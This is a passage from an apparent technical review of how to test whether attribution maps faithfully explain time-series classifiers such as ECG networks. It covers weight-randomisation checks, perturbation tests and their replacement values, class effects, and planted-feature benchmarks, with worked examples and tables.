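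High self-consistency does not prove faithfulness either. A program that colours the trace by its height would score a perfect 1, because its output does not depend on the network.

### Randomising the weights

The third check catches that kind of program. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced it after noticing that an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any model, produced pictures much like some attribution maps. Their procedure is as follows:

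1. Make a map of the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input, until nothing the network has learned remains.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

If a map hardly changes when randomising the weights erases everything the network has learned, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. A second version of the test shuffles the labels instead and trains a new network on them, which it can only do by memorising. A map that looks the same for this network and the one trained on the true labels is unrelated to the real link between signals and labels.

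On images, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed both versions of the test, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores. When they did, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but when they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers.

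A small example shows how this can happen. Take three readings of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2, and suppose a trained model has slopes of 3, 1 and 2, while a randomised one has slopes of −1, −2 and 1. Gradient times input gives these scores:

| Model | Reading 0.1 | Reading 1.0 | Reading 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Randomised | −0.1 | −2.0 | 0.2 |

The readings rank in the same order for both models when sorted by the absolute value of their attributions, so the rank correlation is 1. When the signs are kept, the correlation is −0.5. The tall reading dominates both maps, and a display that ignores signs would hide almost everything that changed.

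Arends and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer version on one network, for atrial fibrillation. All the maps lost much of their resemblance to the originals within the first three steps, about as fast as the network lost its accuracy. Most ended near zero correlation, but Saliency, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation declined more slowly and kept some correlation even when every layer was random.

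Two other studies ran the check on time series. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) used public datasets such as engine recordings and pedestrian counts. *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG* (Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, 2023) used simulated brain recordings. The table shows whether the maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights.

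| Method | Adebayo and colleagues (images) | Löffler and colleagues (various series) | Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (simulated EEG) | Arends and colleagues (ECG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Saliency) | Changed | Changed | Stayed similar | Kept some similarity |
| Guided Backpropagation | Stayed similar | Often stayed similar | Stayed similar | Kept some similarity |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed similar | Often stayed similar | Mixed | Changed |
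| Integrated gradients | Only the signs changed | Changed | Not tested | Changed |
| LRP | Not tested | Often stayed similar | Changed | Not tested |

Only Guided Backpropagation did badly every time. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which this method partly reconstructs the input, which would explain why the model's weights matter so little. But this result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

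The signs of the attributions may explain some of the other contradictions. Arends and colleagues used the software package Captum, whose Saliency function returns absolute values by default. If they kept that default, their Saliency maps had no signs that randomisation could change. This could also explain why Saliency did not correlate with gradient times input, which keeps its signs.

### Why a good map can keep some similarity

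A network with random weights still responds to its input. Adebayo and colleagues show that attribution maps for a very simple convolutional network mostly pick out edges. On an ECG the sharpest edges are in the QRS complex, so a trained and an untrained network might both respond most strongly there. In that case, faithful maps of the two networks would overlap.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give several reasons to expect an overlap when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't use part of the input, that part can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. Some networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs remained correlated with the original ones, and a faithful map should reflect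 that correlation.

Their third reason is statistical. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into the next layer, and every unit in the first group is at least ten times as active as any in the second. According to their formula, if the weights are random, the second group contributes more only about 3% of the time. The parts of the input that produced the strong activity therefore tend to stay prominent.

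A bad map can also score very well on the weight randomisation test. Binder and colleagues prove that, with the usual image similarity measure, maps of unrelated random noise score almost perfectly because no two are alike. Noisy methods gain an advantage for the same reason. In their tests on images, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient on the randomisation test, but better on a test that blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output.

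They recommend using the check only to establish whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Unifying VXAI* describes a 2024 revision that reduces one source of noise by averaging the results over noisy copies of the input. Passing the revised check is still not evidence that a method is faithful. Sarpong and Commey call the check necessary but not sufficient. Given the arguments of Binder and colleagues, passing should require only that the map changes noticeably after randomisation, since requiring zero correlation with the original map could reject a faithful one.

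### The mixed record of SmoothGrad

In their last experiment, Arends and colleagues altered the ECG points that each method ranked highest, starting with the top 1% and continuing up to the top 30%. They replaced each point with a value interpolated from its neighbours, plus random noise, and ran the network again. A lower AUROC means the method had identified points the network relied on.

| Method | AUROC after altering the top 30% |
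|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 |
| Saliency, gradient times input, DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 |
| Most other methods | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. SmoothGrad did best on this test and on self-consistency, but its attributions kept some correlation when the model's weights were random.

These results are compatible if a SmoothGrad map combines what a particular network has learned with a general emphasis on steep parts of the beat that any convolutional network would produce. That emphasis would be the same for all ten networks, which would raise self-consistency, and it would remain after randomisation. If the trained networks rely on the steep parts, altering those parts would also ruin the predictions. Comparing the 0.82 with the correlation between maps of different untrained networks would show how much of the consistency comes from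 training.

The result for Grad-CAM is harder to excuse, since the network still worked well after the test altered the 30% of points that Grad-CAM ranked as most important. But the gap between the methods may be partly due to how the test altered the signal. Noise on points scattered over the whole beat could do more damage than noise on a few continuous stretches, which a coarse Grad-CAM map would select. Adding noise to a random 30% of points, once scattered and once in stretches, would show how large this effect is.

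Arends and colleagues conclude that attribution methods do not faithfully reflect how ECG networks behave and should be used only for exploration. The advice is sensible, but the conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Maps can be faithful and still differ between methods and between retrained networks, and the randomisation result comes from only one network. The experiments do justify refusing to accept a map just because a well-known method produced it.

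### Moving the signal and combining the checks

Earlier studies of time series looked for other kinds of inconsistency. A monitoring system usually reads a signal in overlapping windows, so the same heartbeat can appear at the end of one window and in the middle of the next. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) asked whether the heartbeat's saliency map stays the same. They placed each series in one of four channels, at the start, middle or end of a longer window, and filled the rest with random noise. In a second experiment, they swapped the channel containing the series with one containing noise.

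They used Kendall's τ to compare how a method ranked the points of the real signal. τ is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for integrated gradients on a two-lead ECG dataset.

| Network | Signal at a different time | Signal in a different channel |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.954 | 0.967 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.129 | 0.207 |
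| Transformer | 0.315 | 0.415 |

Balestra and colleagues explain that the LSTM looks excellent because its maps favoured the latest time steps, regardless of where the signal was. The LSTM's top-ranked points included only about a quarter of the real signal.

The low figures for the other networks are ambiguous. A network makes a separate prediction for each window, and a change in context may justify using a heartbeat differently. Balestra and colleagues trained new networks for the swapped channels, so their result combines the effects of swapping and retraining. Retraining without the swap would have separated the two effects, but they did not do this. The later results from Utrecht show that retraining alone can change a map a good deal.

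Löffler and colleagues scored nine methods on six properties. Besides randomisation and the effect of altering important points, they measured whether maps differ between classes, stay stable under small changes in the input, look alike for examples of the same class, and fall within a region that a person has labelled. No method was best on all six, and the dataset often affected the scores more than the choice between two convolutional networks did. Grad-CAM scored above average when they altered individual points in order of importance, although it came last on the same kind of test in the Utrecht study. In the journal version, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025) used five measures and again found no method that was best overall.

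They recommend running the checks in a fixed order. A user should first establish that the map depends on the weights and that its top points affect the output. If both hold, the user should test whether the map distinguishes between classes and withstands noise, and finally whether it agrees with labelled regions. In their example, a network trained on engine recordings, this procedure eliminated every method except the gradient and LIME.

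The same example included maps made of random numbers. These scored well on randomisation, as Binder and colleagues would predict, and scored a fairly high 0.57 for the effect of altering their top points. Löffler and colleagues therefore suggest comparing every method's scores with those of a random map.

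## Testing a map by altering the input

If a map correctly shows what a model's output depends on, altering the highest-ranked points should change the output more than altering the lowest-ranked ones. A perturbation test checks whether this happens. It is the most popular test of faithfulness, partly because it requires no known right answer and works on any model the tester can run. The result depends heavily on the values that replace the original ones, and a high score may reflect those values, the class or the model's confidence more than the map.

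### The procedure

1. Pick a series and an output, usually the probability of the predicted class, and rank the time points by their scores.
2. Choose a replacement for the altered points, such as zero.
3. Replace the most relevant points first, a few at a time, and record the output after each step.
4. Go back to the original series and do the same with the least relevant points first.
5. Compare the two curves.

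In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) altered 2% of the points in a series at each step and stopped after altering half of them. Other teams alter short stretches, ranking each stretch by the average score of its points.

The degradation score, which Schulz and colleagues devised for images, is the average gap between the curves. With m steps, and with Lᵢ and Mᵢ for the output after step i when the least and the most relevant points go first, it is:

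DS = (1/m) × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 1 to an arrhythmia in a heartbeat. Altering the input in three steps, starting with the points ranked most relevant, lowers the probability to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Starting with the least relevant points lowers it to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the score is their average, 0.33. A score near zero means that the order made little difference on average, and a negative score means that the probability fell more when the lowest-ranked points were altered first.

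Other versions of the test keep points instead of removing them. Sarpong and Commey describe one measure of each kind. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top points are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top points are kept.

### Why the test needs both curves

Many studies report only the most-relevant-first curve and treat a fast fall as a success. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed that this can mislead on time series. A longer study, *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025), gives four reasons why.

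In one of their examples, the probability fell from 1 to 0 after two steps, whether the most or least relevant points were replaced first. The most-relevant-first curve alone would look excellent, but the replacement had pushed the series so far from the training data that the network could no longer classify it. A random map can also produce a curve that falls at a plausible rate. If a map ranks the points backwards, the most-relevant-first curve only makes it look weak, while the least-relevant-first curve shows that its lowest-ranked points matter most. Averaging over many series can also hide that a method works on only some of them.

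The team therefore proposed three measures. The Decaying Degradation Score (DDS) gives more weight to the early steps, where a good ranking should make the most difference:

DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³, divided by its largest possible value

If the unaltered series counts as i = 1, the heartbeat above has n = 4 and a DDS of 0.32. With gaps of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the ordinary degradation score would still be 0.33, but the DDS would be 0.57. With the same gaps in reverse order, the DDS would be 0.14.

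The Perturbation Effect Size (PES) measures consistency. It is the share of series with a positive DDS minus the share with a negative one, so a method that succeeds on 80% of series and fails on 20% gets 0.6. The Consistency-Magnitude Index (CMI) is the harmonic mean of DDS and PES, so it is low if either is low. A DDS of 0.32 and a PES of 0.6 give a CMI of 0.42.

The CMI ignores the signs when both measures are negative, so a method that ranks points backwards just as consistently also gets 0.42. Šimić and colleagues point out that a user can reverse such a map, but someone who sees only the CMI won't know that it is backwards.

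### The replacement decides what the test measures

A replacement does the same job in the test as a baseline does in an attribution method. Take the model described earlier that adds the height of the R peak (1.0) and the level of the ST segment (0.2), with an output of 1.2:

| Replacement | Output after altering the R peak | Output after altering the ST segment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 | 1.0 |
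| Values from a healthy beat (1.0 and 0.0) | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A map that ranks the R peak first passes the test when the altered values are replaced with zeros and fails when they are replaced with a healthy beat. The results are reversed for a map that ranks the ST segment first. Both maps describe the model correctly, but each passes only when the replacement resembles the baseline used to compute the map.

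This may have affected the largest comparison so far. Šimić and colleagues tested 11 attribution methods and a random map on five datasets, with five types of network and 23 replacements. Feature ablation, another name for occlusion, came first for four of the five network types. They ran it with Captum's default settings, which replace each point with zero, and zero was also one of the replacements that counted most in their ranking. The winning method therefore scored points by altering them in much the same way as the test did.

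Grad-CAM ranked a close second on convolutional networks, and first when each altered stretch covered 10% of the series. It ranked last in the study by Arends and colleagues, which altered individual points. A coarse map like Grad-CAM's probably does better when the test alters whole stretches.

The choice of replacement made a large difference. On engine recordings from the FordA dataset, the best CMI any method reached with one network was 0.45 when the altered stretch repeated the reading just before it, 0.40 with zeros, 0.23 with random noise, and 0.00 with values 100 times larger than any reading in the series. An untrained network should score near zero, and its CMI never exceeded 0.006.

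No single replacement worked best in every case. On a fetal ECG dataset, a copy of the preceding stretch worked best for one convolutional network and zeros worked best for another, although the two networks were about equally accurate. On an anomaly-detection dataset, the extreme replacements were among the best. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on both the data and what the network has learned.

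They recommend three default replacements: zero, the average of the series, and a Laplace filter, which replaces each reading with xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁. Using all three is close to repeating one test. The datasets are scaled to an average of zero, so the first two replacements are identical and get the same scores. The Laplace filter also gives values close to zero wherever the signal is smooth.

To combine the results from different replacements, Šimić and colleagues weight each by the square of the best CMI that any method achieved with it. In their worked example, the best CMI is 0.451 with the series average and 0.049 with noise, so the average counts about 84 times as much. This weighting keeps a destructive replacement from distorting the ranking. But it is somewhat circular, because a replacement gets more weight when some map scores well on it, and those weights then help determine how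 the maps rank.

### When one class hardly reacts

Suppose a network sorts engine recordings into class A, which is quiet and close to zero, and class B, which contains a burst of vibration. The tester replaces points with zero. A class A recording still looks like class A after every step, so its probability stays at about 0.95 whichever order the points are replaced in, and every map, even a perfect one, scores about zero. If class B recordings score 0.33 and the classes are equally common, the average is 0.17. This average makes the method look mediocre, although the test worked only on class B.

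Baer and colleagues looked for this effect in four public datasets, with two networks, five attribution methods and six replacements, plus a range of constant values. They subtract a penalty for the difference between the classes. With two classes, the adjusted score is:

Adjusted DS = average DS − ½ × |DS for class A − DS for class B|

When the classes are the same size, this is the lower of the two class scores. Baer and colleagues sampled 300 series from each class, so we can estimate the other class's score from their results. The table gives these estimates for occlusion maps of the InceptionTime network, with zeros as the replacement.

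| Dataset | Average score | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine recordings) | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordB (noisier engine recordings) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Wafer (anomaly detection) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Nearly all the apparent success came from one class in each dataset. The replacements with the best averages often had the largest differences between classes. On Wafer, replacing points with Gaussian noise instead of zeros changed the average for the same maps from 0.28 to −0.20, so the choice of replacement alone could make occlusion look good or harmful.

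Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes, as in the example with the quiet engine. But a class score near zero could also be accurate. A network may classify an engine as healthy because no fault appears anywhere in the recording. In that case, no point matters much more than the others, and no ranking could score better. Šimić and colleagues similarly suggest that their network needed more time points to recognise an engine without symptoms than one with symptoms.

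Using a replacement that resembles the other class would help separate these explanations. If pieces of class B recordings change the output for a class A recording wherever they are inserted, the evidence for class A is spread out. If they change it only in certain places, the zeros had hidden a real difference. Baer and colleagues recommend testing individual series with several replacements that push the prediction towards different classes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with planted patterns, reports that the classes also differed in how well the maps located the patterns, so part of the effect may come from the maps themselves.

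### Letting other classifiers judge

A single network may react oddly to a replacement, so in *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) train up to five different classifiers, called referees, on the same data and keep those with good accuracy. They then alter the points in the test series that each map ranks highest, from the top 10% up to all of them, and measure how much accuracy each referee loses.

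They use four replacements:

- the average reading at that time step across the dataset;
- a random value drawn around that average;
- the average of all readings in the dataset;
- a random value drawn around the overall average.

For each pair of referee and replacement, they rescale the results so that the best map gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They average these results and rescale them again to get a map's "explanation power".

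Using several replacements helped when the data was hard to classify. On one artificial dataset, the map of the true pattern ranked sixth with a single replacement and first with all four. Using several referees also helped. On recordings of people jumping, a random map ranked above every real one when the only referee was a network with 92% accuracy, but not when all the referees were used.

The random map may have done well because its top points are scattered over the whole series. Scattered changes may do more damage than changes to a few connected stretches, as in the Utrecht test of Grad-CAM. If that explains the result, a fairer control would rank random blocks about as long as the stretches that the real map marks.

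Unlike an ordinary perturbation test, the committee test also measures whether the highlighted parts help classifiers in general to tell the classes apart. Suppose a hospital's network relies on interference from a recording machine, while the committee's classifiers rely on the P wave. A faithful map of the hospital's network would highlight the interference and score low, while a false map that highlights the P wave would score high. Nguyen and colleagues state that they aim to recommend the best explanation for a dataset. Someone judging one installed model should run the test on that model.

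In the study's tests on real data, at least one of the eight attribution methods scored below a random map on 12 of 15 datasets. This is a good reason to include a random map in the comparison.

### Confident predictions get higher scores

In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (November 2026), Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi found that a perturbation score can mostly reflect how confident the network was before the input was altered. They trained two networks to estimate the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm from pictures of single heartbeats. The risk depends on the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. One network received plain black-and-white traces, and the other received the same traces with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk chart.

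Hutchinson and colleagues tested both networks on people with epilepsy from UK Biobank, a large British health study. At the first visit, 125 heartbeats from 17 people were at risk. The network with colour detected 85 and the other detected 23. They measured faithfulness by altering the regions each map marked as important and recording how far the predicted risk fell.

The colour network's maps looked far more faithful than the black-and-white network's. With Guided Backpropagation, for example, the median faithfulness scores were 0.62 and −0.12, respectively. But within the colour network, the median was 0.698 for at-risk beats it had detected and −0.092 for those it had missed. Across attribution methods, the rank correlation between the faithfulness score and the predicted risk ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

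This is partly because the score measures the absolute fall in predicted risk. If altering the marked region cuts the risk from 0.90 to 0.30, the fall is 0.60. If it cuts the risk from 0.09 to 0.03, the fall is only 0.06, although the risk drops by two thirds in both cases. A map of a heartbeat that the network missed can't get a high score, however accurate the map is, because the predicted risk was low to begin with.

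Hutchinson and colleagues therefore compared the networks on the 20 beats that both had classified correctly. The advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and for three methods it reversed. They conclude that most of the original difference came from detecting more cases, not from better explanations. Twenty beats is a small sample, but the correction is right and applies to any comparison between models with different accuracy. Another option is to divide each fall in probability by the starting probability, but the result becomes unstable when the starting probability is tiny.

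### Did the output fall because the input was unrealistic?

The main objection to perturbation tests is that a model's response to an off-distribution input is unreliable evidence. Gumpfer and colleagues avoided the tests for this reason, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) repeats the objection.

This problem can be severe. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed parts of breast scans in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they filled the gaps with a value far darker than anything in the scans, a random ranking scored 0.355 and six attribution methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so there was little difference between them. When they instead blocked the same parts inside the network, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two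 best methods scored 0.336.

Comparing two curves partly solves the problem, because damage unrelated to importance lowers both. But this damage cancels out only if both replacement orders cause equal amounts of it, and on an ECG they often don't. Replacing an R peak of 1 millivolt with zero creates an abrupt drop in the trace, while doing the same to a reading of 0.02 millivolts changes almost nothing. If a map ranks points by signal height, these drops come early when the most relevant points are replaced first, and late when the least relevant are replaced first. The map can then get a good degradation score simply because the network handles such drops poorly.

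#### Interpolated and neighbouring values

Researchers can fill the gap with a line between the points on either side, or with a copy of a neighbouring stretch. Both methods avoid most sharp edges, but they can leave a raised ST segment almost unchanged, as Dynamask's local average does. The segment then appears not to matter even if the model relies on it.

Šimić and colleagues found that gentle replacements gave uneven results. Two that smooth the signal did about as badly on average as the deliberately absurd values, or worse, because they keep the overall shape. On the fetal ECGs, cubic interpolation (fitting a curve through nearby points) did poorly on short stretches but was the best replacement for long ones. They did not test a generative model, which could supply more realistic values, but they doubt it would solve the problem because it learns from the data and has no information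 about which features the network relies on.

#### Several replacements

If a map does well whether parts of the input are replaced with zeros, noise or neighbouring stretches, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one replacement. Recent papers increasingly use several replacements. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports its results under three, and *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) defines three for its deletion test, with random and reversed rankings as controls.

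The main drawback is the computing time. If each step alters 2.5% of a series and the test stops at half, one map needs 40 runs of the model. Testing ten methods with five replacements on 1,000 series takes 2 million runs. Averaging the results can also hide an important disagreement, such as the change of sign on Wafer.

#### Retraining

Turbé and colleagues (2023) added the same kind of noise to the network's training data so that the altered series would resemble what it was trained on. They tested six attribution methods on three types of network and three datasets, one of them artificial. One of their measures records the effect of altering the most important points, and the other combines the effects of altering the most and the least important ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found cases where evaluation measures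 disagreed substantially, and it suggests that adding this noise in training is key to consistent rankings.

But someone choosing a method for an existing model usually can't retrain it, as Šimić and colleagues point out. Retraining also produces a different network, so a map that passes the test on the new network may still fail on the one the hospital uses.

The ROAR (remove and retrain) method removes the top-ranked points from every series, trains a new network on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. This shows whether the removed points contained information that the rest of the series lacks. If neighbouring readings are nearly equal, the new network can often use the neighbours instead, so accuracy hardly falls even if the original network relied entirely on the removed points.

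As a compromise, *F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes briefly fine-tuning the model on inputs with random parts masked. On a dataset of boiler readings, ROAR and the ordinary test both failed to distinguish between explanations, while the fine-tuned version did better. On two text datasets, the ordinary test and the fine-tuned version gave almost the same results, so unrealistic inputs are not always a serious problem. Fine-tuning takes less computation than full retraining, but it still changes the model under test.

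### What to report

A perturbation score is hard to interpret without knowing how the tester obtained it. A useful report would include the following:

1. **The set-up.** State which output the map explains, whether the ranking uses the signs of the scores, how long each altered stretch is and how much of the series the test alters.
2. **The replacements.** Use at least three that really differ, such as zeros, a neighbouring stretch and values from a typical series of another class. Give the result for each one separately.
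3. **Results by class.** Show the spread within each class as well as the average, and compare models only on series where their starting probabilities are similar.
4. **A random-ranking control.** Rank random blocks that are about as long as the stretches marked by the real map.
5. **A signal-height control.** Rank the points by how far each reading is from its replacement, without using the model.

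The spread matters because a highly significant average can still be a poor predictor of the result for one series. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested maps on 30 series and found a clear advantage over random rankings, but in its deletion test the results varied between series by about as much as the average advantage. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024), a follow-up to the work of Turbé and colleagues, recommends plotting the whole distribution for this reason.

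Random rankings are a common control. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, subtracts the result for random rankings from its faithfulness score. *NVExplain* (2026) applies the control to forecasting models, which have no class probability to track. A ranking passes if replacing its top-ranked past readings changes the forecast by at least a set amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked readings does. Rankings based on a model's attention weights passed 54.2% of the time on weather data, compared with 7.4% for random rankings. On exchange-rate data they passed 13.3% of the time, less often than random rankings (17.3%).

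The signal-height control is less common, but on an ECG it is the harder one to beat. A random ranking rarely singles out the R peak, while many attribution methods do so whatever the network has learned. The following invented results for one ECG network show how the two controls work together:

| Replacement | Class | Map | Random blocks | Signal height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Arrhythmia | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
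| Zero | Normal | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Neighbouring stretch | Arrhythmia | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Neighbouring stretch | Normal | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Typical beat of the other class | Arrhythmia | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Typical beat of the other class | Normal | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The map's score of 0.33 is much better than the random control's, but only slightly better than that of a ranking that ignores the network. The zeros also provide no information about normal beats. With the other two replacements, the map clearly beats both controls in both classes, which is better evidence for it. If it had beaten them only for arrhythmias, a cardiologist would have reason to use the map for those beats and ignore it for normal ones.

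## Testing a map against a known answer

Perturbation tests are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what the right map of a real heart trace looks like. Researchers can instead make artificial series with a pattern in a known place, train a model to classify the series by that pattern, and check whether the attribution map marks it. This test needs no replacement values, but it assumes that the model uses the pattern, and some models don't.

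### Planting a feature and scoring the map

The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) builds each series as a sum:

series = background + planted feature

The background can be random noise or a seasonal wave. The feature, such as a short pulse, is zero outside a chosen window. The package records that window as the right answer.

Scoring a map means marking its top-ranked points a few at a time and computing precision and recall at each step. Precision is the share of marked points that lie in the window containing the feature, and recall is the share of the window's points marked so far. For example, if a series has ten points, the feature occupies points 4 to 6, and the map ranks point 5 first, followed by 9, 4 and 6, then marking those four points gives a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1.

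| Points marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5, 9, 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5, 9, 4, 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines these into one number. A common estimate is the average precision at the steps where recall rises, here (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.806. A random map has an AUPRC of about p, the share of the series that the window fills, so long features make every map look better. The normalised version corrects for this:

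Normalised AUPRC = (AUPRC − p) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the example scores 0.72. A random map scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Some studies use simpler scores. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring point lies in the window. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls inside the window, much like the coverage score that Gumpfer and colleagues used with guideline masks.

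### The founding benchmark

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues made 70 artificial datasets by combining ten layouts with seven kinds of background. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps. In most layouts, they added 1 to the readings in a chosen region for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The region could be a large box covering more than 35% of the readings, a small box covering less than 10%, a few channels over most of the series, or most channels over a short stretch. Some regions stayed in place and others moved from series to series. In two layouts, the region's position determined the class.

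They trained four types of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer. They applied ten attribution methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and reported results only for networks with over 95% accuracy.

The maps often found the right time steps but not the right channels. When one channel had a high score at a time step, nearly all the others did too. On an intensive-care record, such a map might show that something mattered at 3 a.m. but not whether it was the heart rate or the blood pressure. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did, and many methods did little better than a random ranking.

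The same methods worked better on data with only one axis, either time or channels. Ismail and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into series with 28 channels and 28 steps, and the TCN's maps were hard to read. When they put the same pixels into one channel of 784 steps, the maps became clear. Maps were also clear for an image network that treated the whole series as a picture. The researchers concluded that the methods fail to separate time from channel, but left the mathematical reason open.

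Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any attribution method:

1. Set every channel at one time step to zero, make the map again, and add up the absolute changes in its scores. This is the step's time relevance.
2. For steps whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, do the same with one channel at a time to get each channel's relevance.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get the final score.

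The table shows the results for the TCN on a large box that stayed in place and on one that moved. Each score is the area under a precision, recall or precision-recall curve, so higher is better.

| Method | Fixed box: both | Fixed box: precision | Fixed box: recall | Moving box: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.241 |
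| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.335 |

TSR raised the gradient's combined score by a fifth for the fixed box and by half for the moving one, but neither resulting score was good. It did not clearly improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP. It also requires a lot of computation. With 50 steps and 50 channels, one explanation needs 2,550 maps if no step falls below the threshold, and about 300 if nine tenths do.

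A faster version needs only 100 maps because it scores each channel once for the whole series, but scoring this way can reintroduce the confusion. Suppose only heart rate matters in the first hour and only blood pressure in the second, to the same extent. Both hours then have the same relevance and so do both channels, so all four products of hour and channel relevance are equal.

Later results for TSR are mixed. *WinTSR* (2024), which proposes a successor that works on windows of time, compared TSR with other methods on the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. Removing the readings that TSR ranked highest greatly changed the predictions, but keeping only those readings did not reproduce the original predictions. The successor ranked first overall, and ordinary feature ablation came second.

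### Eight datasets with two classes each

In their follow-up study of June 2025, Baer and colleagues compared planted-feature scores with perturbation scores on much simpler data. Each series had one channel of 150 points of random noise, to which they added a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contained the same type of feature, but in class 1 it was either twice as tall (an amplitude of 2 instead of 1) or twice as long (60 points instead of 30). The four features and two contrasts gave eight datasets. They placed each feature at random so that a network could not classify by position.

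They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series per dataset, then used the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion to make maps of 300 others. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, where it was 72%. The table shows the normalised AUPRC for each class, averaged over both networks and all three methods.

| Feature | Height differs: class 0 | Height differs: class 1 | Length differs: class 0 | Length differs: class 1 |
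|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The maps located the taller or longer feature better in seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the dataset with level shifts of different lengths, where the maps for class 1 were about as good as random ones.

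Baer and colleagues then computed the degradation score for the same maps by replacing points with zeros or noise, altering as many points as the feature contained. This score favoured class 0 in six of the eight datasets, nearly the reverse of the first result. For ResNet's occlusion maps of sine waves that differed in height, the normalised AUPRC was 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1. By contrast, the degradation score with zeros was 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1.

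The two scores also barely agreed about individual series. Within each dataset and class, their average rank correlation was between −0.18 and 0.29. Low correlations are less surprising if the maps within a class are all about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect, but this does not explain the reversal between classes as easily.

### Why the two scores might disagree

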